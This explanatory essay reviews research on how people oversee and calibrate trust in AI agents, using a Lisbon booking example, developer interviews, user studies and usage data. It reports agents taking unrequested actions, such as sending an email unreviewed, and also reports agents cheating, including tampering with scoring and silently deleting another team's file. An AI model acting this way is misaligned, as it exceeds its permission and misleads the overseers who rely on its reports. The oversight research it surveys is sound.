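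The father who asked for a trip to Lisbon could have stopped the agent at any time in those 25 minutes. The right time was when it left the airline's site for a travel agency with a stricter fare. Even if he had been watching, he might not have known that a different site could mean different conditions, so he might not have seen a reason to stop it.

### Four conditions for stepping in

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

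- *Knowledge* is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and which parts of the task need attention.
- *Observation* means seeing and being able to interpret the agent's steps, assumptions and sources as well as its final output.
- *Control* is the ability to direct how the agent works, for example by limiting its access to data or ruling out a course of action.
- *Intervention* means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the agent before an error grows.

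Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh examined, companies put most effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A complete log is not enough for observation. In a test they cite, a team of five agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words.

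Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows an error that users could miss even with every control available. The laboratory tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, the agent had to use data from a video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and passed.

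The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team, which knew how a biologist would do the calculation, discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the record of the agent's steps. Someone with only the output file could have stopped or rerun the agent but would have had no reason to. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer, and the file would have looked just as tidy.

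This team's job is to look for flaws in agents, so it looked harder than most users would. The case shows that such failures happen, but not how often. Passi and Singh also do not test whether people who meet all four conditions catch more errors.

### Limits and plans set before the run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Samir Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society primer, so the two sources are not independent.

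All 17 saw a need to constrain agents, but they put very different amounts of work into it. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved a file of basic instructions about the project, while a third used the default settings and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One used an agent that another team had set up and could not choose its model.

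Joint planning took more effort. Developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately. One developer wrote the central part of the code when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. Another had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere.

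The developers found it hard to know how much to specify. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent would write code for only that route, whereas a good programmer would add a setting for the length of the stop. Nobody can spell out everything that seems obvious, and the developers could not always predict when guiding the agent would take more effort than it saved.

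The biology laboratory had the same problem. Its scientists debated whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with little more than the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that also supplied intermediate steps and helper code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. The extra guidance in the maximal prompt took up the scientists' time and used more tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run.

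### Monitoring and redirecting a run

The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the few who did only skimmed it. By contrast, most of Pu and colleagues' interviewees often watched. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants saw little need to watch because they had divided the work into small jobs that finished quickly. These participants also had reason to doubt the reasoning they would see. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded very confident when it was wrong.

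Some developers looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One noticed that an agent would start "doing random things" after 30 minutes to an hour.

Developers who noticed a problem partway through a task often could not fix it. Two described trying to correct the agent at that point as inefficient or unreliable. One said that even with the right information, "it doesn't get back on track", so the only solution was to abandon the run, rewrite the prompt and start again.

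A well-chosen signal can make problems easier to notice. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, he can see that something has already gone wrong without reading the agent's log.

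Some errors don't show in the plot. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so if an agent moves data between these two programming languages without adjusting for the difference, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right, so finding the error requires someone who knows it can happen. This is why Passi and Singh treat knowledge as a separate condition from observation.

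### Shortcuts in later review

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. Code they had not written was slow to read. One developer who wanted to change a font size first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

How carefully they reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One of them read and approved every line that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would expect explanations of exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

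Many took shortcuts to save time. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This is risky because agents sometimes depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's logs showed. Others skimmed summaries, lists of functions or the agent's diagrams of its own code.

Many treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the product should do. This approach is coherent, but it requires people to read the tests carefully instead of the code. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had all passed the required checks.

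Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers matched. That is reasonable if the agents make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar material may make some of the same ones.

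Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They have a point, since a developer who reads everything an agent writes may save little time. But the shortcuts are less independent than they seem, because an agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the misunderstanding in the plan, code, tests and summary it writes.

The interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through. They also date from mid-2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks may give people more reason to monitor an agent as it works, but they also give them more to keep track of.

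### Why preventing problems can do more than catching them

If redirecting an agent often fails, preventing problems should work better than relying on users to correct them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they kept the person involved.

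Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at correcting these actions once they were visible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust.

A simple formula shows how much each part matters:

*harm rate* = *P*(problem) × [1 − *P*(noticed) × *P*(corrected if noticed)]

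*P*(problem) is the probability that the agent does something harmful during a run. The product inside the brackets is the share of problems that the user notices and corrects. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share left uncorrected. The table uses invented values.

| Situation | Problem | Noticed | Corrected if noticed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
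| Half as many problems | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Twice as many noticed | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| All noticed | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Twice as many noticed, all of them corrected | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

At the starting point, the user notices 40% of the problems and corrects half of those, so only a fifth are stopped. Halving the number of problems halves the harm, whatever share of them the user stops. Doubling the share that the user notices reduces the harm by only a quarter, because half of the noticed problems still go uncorrected. Even if the user noticed every problem, more harm would remain than if a plan halved the number of problems.

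If users already stop more than a third of problems, doubling the share they notice reduces harm more than preventing half of the problems. For example, if users notice half of all problems and correct 80% of those, preventing half of the problems cuts the harm rate from 0.12 to 0.06, while noticing every problem cuts it to 0.04.

The formula also assumes that users notice and correct the same share of problems regardless of which ones remain. But a plan may remove mostly obvious errors and leave those that are harder to spot. When an agent causes fewer problems, researchers also see fewer attempts to correct them, so any improvement in correction is harder to detect. This may partly explain the weaker result for correction.

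Interviews and other qualitative evidence in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that whether people stepped in depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement, as well as on which controls they had. The father might have watched the agent open the travel agency's site without realising that he needed to step in.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites deliberately make risky moments hard to recognise, using design tricks called *dark patterns*. A typical one is a pre-ticked box that agrees to share the customer's data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to complete 16 tasks, each containing one dark pattern, on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser.

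The supervisors watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, show approval by letting it continue, or show disagreement by skipping the rest. The researchers did not mention dark patterns beforehand.

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25% | 50% |
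| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 tasks | 90% | 98% |

People avoided the trick more often under supervision in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper counts 14 improvements, apparently including the ties. Each task had only 10 to 12 people in each condition, so one or two people can change the percentages a lot.

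Some of this improvement came from Operator rather than from human vigilance. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided the tricks in those other 11 tasks and had stopped to ask the user in the five listed separately. In the 11, supervisors mostly just had to let Operator continue. In the five, they avoided the trick only 54% of the time on average. That was still better than the 33% they managed alone, and these may be the hardest tricks. But the result suggests that users can give the wrong answer even when an agent stops to ask at the right moment.

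Supervisors often succeeded by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they had never identified. This was safe in the study because an abandoned purchase counted as a success and had no downside for the supervisor, but at home the person would still need to buy the item.

Tang and colleagues also found that supervision narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. The gap is small, but the interviews suggest it arose because several people looked only at the product the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then looked at the site again and realised the bags might be too small.

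The interface also took effort to follow. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight people described switching between the two and often missing something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had chosen a product, which left them less attention for the web page. They were happy to let an agent fill in forms or find a setting, but wanted to make purchases and other important choices themselves. They were frustrated when the agent chose between several reasonable options without asking.

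### Deliberate friction and the time it costs

Passi and Singh argue that oversight needs some friction, at points where a user can inspect, question or redirect the agent before a small error grows, although companies usually sell agents as a way to remove friction from work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to add it. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not influence them. At important moments, the software could show the user the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The agent could also offer several options instead of one to accept or refuse. One of Tang and colleagues' participants asked to see the top three products before deciding.

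Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer misses one, the employer could give them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Many of their ideas draw on research into AI advice and older forms of automation, so the proposals still need testing with agents.

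The obvious objection is that people delegate in order to save time. A check saves time only if it takes less than this:

*expected time saved* = *P*(problem) × *P*(the check catches and fixes it) × time lost if the problem surfaces later

Suppose one run in five has a problem that would waste 40 minutes, and a two-minute check catches and fixes half of these problems. The check saves an average of four minutes per run, so it is worth doing. If better agents reduce the problem rate to one in 20, the check saves only one minute, and skipping it is a sensible way to save time. The time saved also depends on when an error occurs, and the checkpoints tested by Zhou and colleagues saved the most when it came early.

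Time is a poor measure of mistakes that do other kinds of harm. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the father will waste 1,940 euros on a trip his family cannot take, and a two-minute check catches half of such mistakes, the check is worth about 48 euros. The case for friction is therefore much stronger for payments, deletions and messages to other people than for browsing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* similarly recommends a preview or approval before high-impact actions, and a log and a later check for low-risk ones.

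The same framework recommends using drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin for deletions where possible. These give the user more time to notice a mistake without interrupting the agent. If the agent had chosen a fare with free cancellation for 24 hours, the father could have read the conditions that evening.

Effort before the run has the best support so far. In Chen and colleagues' study, planning was associated with fewer problems, and in Yang and colleagues' tests of coding agents, a sentence stating the limits was enough to keep the agents within them. The user also has to make this effort only once per task. But no plan covers every obstacle, so it makes sense to add a rule about when the agent should check with the user. If the father had told the agent, "Ask me before you use another site," it would have asked him at the moment that mattered. He would have had to think of that rule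 in advance, though, and a longer list of such rules would bring back the interruptions he wanted to avoid.

An employee who supervises an agent may not be free to decide how much time to spend checking its work. Passi and Singh recommend that employers count oversight as part of the job and specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or order a rerun. Otherwise employees may take the blame for failures they could not prevent. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. An employee whose target is the number of tasks completed has a good reason to approve the agent's steps without checking them.

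## How trust in an agent grows, and whether it is deserved

People check an agent less once they trust it, which is sensible only if the agent is reliable at the task they have given it.

John Lee and Katrina See set out the usual distinction between trust and reliance in a 2004 review of automation research. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an answer or leaving an agent to work unwatched. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) notes that the two are closely related but that neither directly reflects the other. For example, an accountant may trust an agent's figures and still recalculate them before signing a tax return, while a clerk with a hundred invoices to process may accept figures they doubt.

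### Two ways to be wrong about an agent

Overreliance and underreliance are easiest to compare as rates:

*overreliance* = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

*underreliance* = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table shows three invented users.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
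|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 20% | 80% | 68 |
| Checks the doubtful ones | 76 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 92 |

If an agent is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts 80% of its answers at random has matched their trust to its average reliability, yet makes more mistakes than one who accepts everything. A user who checks the doubtful answers may also accept 80%, but mostly the right ones. Lee and See therefore considered both whether the overall level of trust is right and how specific it is, meaning whether it rises and falls with the particular function a system performs.

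As with permission requests, nobody can calculate these rates without knowing which outputs were wrong.

### Changes with experience in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. It covers Claude Code and the interface other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. Its three best-known results use different units.

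| Measure | Unit | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve | Share of sessions | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Interruptions by the user | Share of turns | About 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Longest one in a thousand turns | Minutes | Under 25 (late September 2025) | Over 45 (early January 2026) |

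A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. One session can contain many turns. The figures for auto-approve and interruptions compare people with different amounts of experience, while the figure for the longest turns compares turns from different dates.

The median turn took only about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, so the growth in long turns comes from a small number of ambitious uses. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic notes that until then they had grown smoothly, without a jump when a new model came out, which suggests that people were gradually giving the agent more autonomy, as well as getting better models.

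Newer figures are less complete. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a company newsletter, reports that the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour and that over 80% of long turns involve little supervision. Another analysis by Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, so people can gain experience very quickly. Since Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, new users no longer have to choose to give up permission prompts, so the February comparison would be hard to repeat.

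### Better supervisors, different users or less care

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approve and interruptions as a sign that users change how they supervise with experience. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. If this is right, the change would be sensible, and the 93% approval rate for permission prompts would be a poor measure of how well experienced users supervise.

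Some of the rise in interruptions may be a side effect of turning the prompts off. A user who sees a prompt can object by refusing it, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt *m*% of turns when they approve each action and *a*% when they don't, however experienced they are. If auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, and sessions of both kinds have equally many turns, then:

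0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21, so turning off the prompts could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted 21 times as often without prompts as with them. That gap seems too large, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how much of the rise comes from turning off the prompts.

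Users also interrupt for different reasons, and only some interruptions are evidence that they were watching for mistakes. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

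Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as a good sign too, and given the higher success rate, it probably is. But if both a rise and a fall in interventions can mean good supervision, the number of interventions alone can't show whether people are supervising well.

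The figures could also change without any individual becoming more trusting. Suppose two-thirds of new users are casual and use auto-approve in 10% of sessions, and one-third are enthusiasts who use it in 40%. The average is 20%. If all the casual users leave before their 750th session, the average among those who remain is 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. This is plausible because the comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and they needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study came out. Following the same people from their first session would rule this out.

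Anthropic acknowledges that experienced people may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. It gives similar reasons for the decline in the longest turns after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Such changes in users and tasks could also affect the other two measures.

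Complacency would also lead people to auto-approve more, but on its own it would not explain why they interrupt more often. The data are therefore evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention. They don't rule out partial complacency, where people notice when an agent is slow or obviously lost but miss errors that look like success. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated to agents were no better at finding silent defects than people who rarely did. A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful over time.

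All three processes are probably at work. The usage data don't include the number of errors that users missed. Researchers could plant the same kinds of error in users' tenth and seven-hundredth sessions and compare how many the users catch in each.

Results from programming may not carry over to other work. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer often takes as much expertise as producing it. Across other companies' products, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which are probably the hardest to check. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits and suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

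### Plans that look right

He and colleagues tested whether people judge an agent more accurately when they take part in its work. They recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who produced too many poor plans. Each participant did six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

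Participants were in four groups: one watched the agent plan and act, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action, and one could do both. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted how the agent had carried it out. They earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and scored each person's trust like this:

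*calibrated trust* = 1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5

*calibrated trust* = 0 otherwise

The average was 0.51 in the group that only watched and 0.50 in the other three. Three of the agent's six original plans had flaws, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 0.50.

The table shows the 63 people who only watched. The last column is the share whose trust in the result matched what had happened.

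| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct | Trust matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 48% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 51% |
| Alarm | Perfect | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Return flight | Perfect | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Trip to Japan | Perfect | 81% | 6% | 37% |

On average, people in this group trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the perfect ones. Their problem was more that they couldn't tell the two apart than that they were too trusting.

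The currency task shows why editing didn't help much. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in a single step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. To notice the flaw, users had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how the software turned steps into actions, because the plan included everything they had requested. Among people who could edit plans, the success rate on this task rose from zero to only 10–13%.

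Of the 121 people who had the editing tools, 104 changed at least one plan. But they could not see what action a step would produce, or go back to the plan once the agent had started, so editing gave them more to do but little new evidence about whether the agent would succeed. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)," and would have preferred to plan, test and then revise.

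People's edits also made good plans worse. In the alarm task, the average rating fell from a perfect 5.0 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, and trust became less accurate. Perhaps people trusted a plan more because they thought they had just improved it, but the experiment did not test this. Those who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident in the plans, but being slightly more doubtful of every plan does not help people pick out the bad ones.

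Correcting actions as they happened was more useful, at least when the mistake was visible. In the Japan task, the plan was fine but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Letting people approve or correct each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

The researchers' score for trust in plans has a weakness. They asked whether a plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the flawed plan for the credit card payment did so 78% of the time. People who trusted that plan had good reason to, but they were scored as wrong. In the Japan task, people were scored as right for trusting a plan that almost always ended badly. The researchers also measured trust in the result, which avoids this problem because it uses the actual outcome. That score averaged between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups, so involvement did not improve it either.

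People who had used automatic assistants more often tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.28) and were slightly worse at judging its results (−0.20). GPT-3.5-turbo made mistakes that current models would avoid, and participants risked no real money because the payments were simulated. But better models also write more convincing plans, so people may still struggle to tell a good plan from a flawed one.

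### Regretting an action that went well

In the simulation, people mainly had to judge whether the agent was right, but with a real agent they also have to decide what it may do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. None had used it before. They rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

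| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was similar in four tasks and lower for the email to a professor, although the researchers had considered the assignment task the most serious because handing in the wrong file could cost a student a grade. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students named this as a concern. The email could not be taken back once the professor had received it, whereas in the assignment task the agent only identified a file, which the student could open before submitting anything.

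The researchers call the students' reaction *delegation regret*. The person understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job well enough, but would not have authorised it to act without asking. Even a very reliable agent can cause delegation regret, because doing a task well is different from having permission to do it.

One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but wrote that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". These statements are compatible because the student gave the instruction before the email existed, and agreeing that an agent should write and send something is different from approving the exact words. Similarly, the request in the Lisbon example left the details of the fare open, and the agent chose one that nobody could change.

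Smaller surprises had a similar effect. Eight students had not expected OpenClaw to save their schedule as a file. They found the schedule useful but would have liked to know about the file.

The evidence for delegation regret is limited. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the quality of the message. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and only the email task involved contacting another person. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of an outside audience. They also tested a version of OpenClaw that sends messages without a preview, so the students were partly reacting to that design decision.

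Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust task by task. They found that trust varied between tasks, but they did not compare it with how often OpenClaw succeeds at each one. A student could trust OpenClaw less with email than with other tasks and still trust it more than its success rate with email justifies.

When people complain publicly about AI agents, they often object that the agent did more than they wanted. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labelled 43% of the reports as overeagerness, the largest category, and judged that about 41% of all the incidents did no real damage. The reports are unverified and come from people annoyed enough to write them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. They do show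 that people object to agents overstepping even when little goes wrong.

### What new users expect

Trust starts before a person has any experience of an agent, and advertising shapes it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) examined how companies described 102 products sold as AI agents, some of which were not agents in any strict sense. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and researching or giving advice. The researchers then set one task for each group and watched 31 people who were new to agents each attempt two of the tasks with OpenAI's Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent.

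Most people completed their tasks reasonably well, partly because the researchers had chosen simple ones. But many did not know what the agent could do or what it needed from them. Some gave it only the first step, expecting to supply the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others felt they had to put everything in the first message, and one said, "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect".

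Operator sometimes asked people to take over the browser to sign in to a slide-making website. One participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves and complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". The request was reasonable, but the participant had expected the agent to make slides without an outside website. Mistaken expectations like this can lower trust in an agent that is working as designed.

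It can also keep trust too high. Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that it had failed. Some blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. People have a reason to lower their trust in an agent only if they notice a failure and attribute it to the agent. Participants tended to speak well of both agents even when tasks failed, though the agents' novelty may have contributed to this.

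Shome and colleagues did not compare agents with chatbots, and some of this confusion will fade with practice. A more lasting lesson from their usability ratings is that trying an agent on one task can give a poor idea of how usable it is for another. On a scale from 0 to 100, Operator scored 88.8 for planning a holiday and 69.8 for making slides, while Manus scored 78.0 and 90.6.

### When the model changes

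People may also keep trusting an agent after the model behind it has changed. Many products let users switch between models without changing the interface, and companies replace their models every few months. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating an AI to be more accurate on average can still make the person and the AI perform worse as a team, if the new version fails in cases where the user had learned to rely on the old one.

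Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

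Suppose a user has learned to check one run in ten, and a check always catches any cheating in that run. The right-hand column shows how much cheating the user would miss if everyday tasks were like Gray Swan's.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Unnoticed cheating per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 167 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 565 |

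A habit that is quite safe with GPT-6.2 Astra would be reckless with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A familiar brand is not much of a guide either, since three of these models come from Google, and two of those, Neon and Hydrogen, came out within a week of each other. Gray Swan chose scenarios that would reveal cheating, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower, and the large differences between models matter more here than the exact percentages.

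Cheating is also a failure that can raise trust. An agent that tampers with a test seems to have passed it, so people who judge agents by their apparent record may prefer it to one that disappoints them by giving up on the task.

### Telling users what an agent is good at

If reliability depends on both the task and the model, people would benefit from knowing how reliable a particular model is for their task. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users how well each model does on the type of task they are about to delegate. The information comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one.

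Gu sorted the questions on the site into 30 types according to their meaning and calculated two numbers. The capability score belongs to one model and one type of task. The risk score belongs to the type of task as a whole:

*capability score* = comparisons the model won / comparisons the model took part in

*risk score* = comparisons that ended in a tie / all comparisons

The software would show the user how it had classified each request, and the user could correct the classification. It would then choose the model with the highest capability score. If the risk score was above a set limit, it would add a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a check by another model. It would also show the user why it had chosen that model and keep a record.

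So far, Gu has shown only that knowing the type of task makes it easier to predict which model will win a comparison and how difficult a question is. No users took part, so nobody knows whether the scores would lead people to accept fewer wrong outputs or reject fewer right ones.

The scores also measure which answers people prefer, rather than how reliable a model is. If a model wins 60 of 100 comparisons, people preferred its answer 60 times, but both answers may have been wrong. A tie may mean that a question is hard, or so easy that both models answered it well. Chatbot Arena's data consist of single answers, whereas an agent can fail at any of dozens of steps. A better cue would be the share of similar tasks that the agent had completed correctly, with an independent check of the results, but this is much more expensive to collect.

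Good information about an AI might not be enough to improve people's decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, showing an AI's confidence helped people trust it at the right times but did not make their decisions more accurate. People also need knowledge the AI lacks to correct it when it is likely to be wrong. Gu warns that a high score could cause overreliance, and proposes showing a model's limitations beside the score.

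A cue also has to cover the risky part of the task. Software would probably have classified the father's request for a trip to Lisbon as travel planning, and a good agent might deserve a high score in that category. The score would have been accurate for finding flights and hotels, but he couldn't have learned from it whether the agent would point out the fare conditions.

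## The feeling of having done it oneself

Suppose the father approves the itinerary and the family enjoys Lisbon. If a friend asks who arranged the trip, he will probably say that he did. He named the city and the budget and pressed the button to pay, but the agent chose the flights, the hotel and the room. His sense of agency is the degree to which he experiences the trip as his own doing, and it can change even when he trusts the agent completely.

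*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) explains that psychologists distinguish the *feeling of agency* from the *judgement of agency*. The feeling accompanies an action as it happens. Someone who flips a switch and sees a light come on knows without thinking that they did it. They are most likely to notice the feeling when the light stays off. The judgement comes afterwards, when the person considers what happened and decides whether they caused it. The father's answer to his friend is a judgement, and he could give the same answer whether or not he felt in control while the agent worked.

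### Measuring a feeling with a clock

Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much they caused an outcome. They need an indirect measure for the feeling, because asking about it makes people reflect. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people chose to press a key that caused a tone, they perceived the press and the tone as closer together in time than they really were, an effect Haggard called *intentional binding*. When the movement was involuntary, they perceived the two events as further apart.

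*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, describes the original method. People watch a clock hand that goes round in about two and a half seconds, and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. A quicker method is to ask them how long the interval lasted:

*estimation error* = estimated interval − actual interval

If the tone comes 500 milliseconds after the press and a person estimates 430, the error is −70 milliseconds. People misjudge short intervals for many reasons, so researchers mostly compare errors between conditions. They interpret a more negative error as a stronger feeling of agency.

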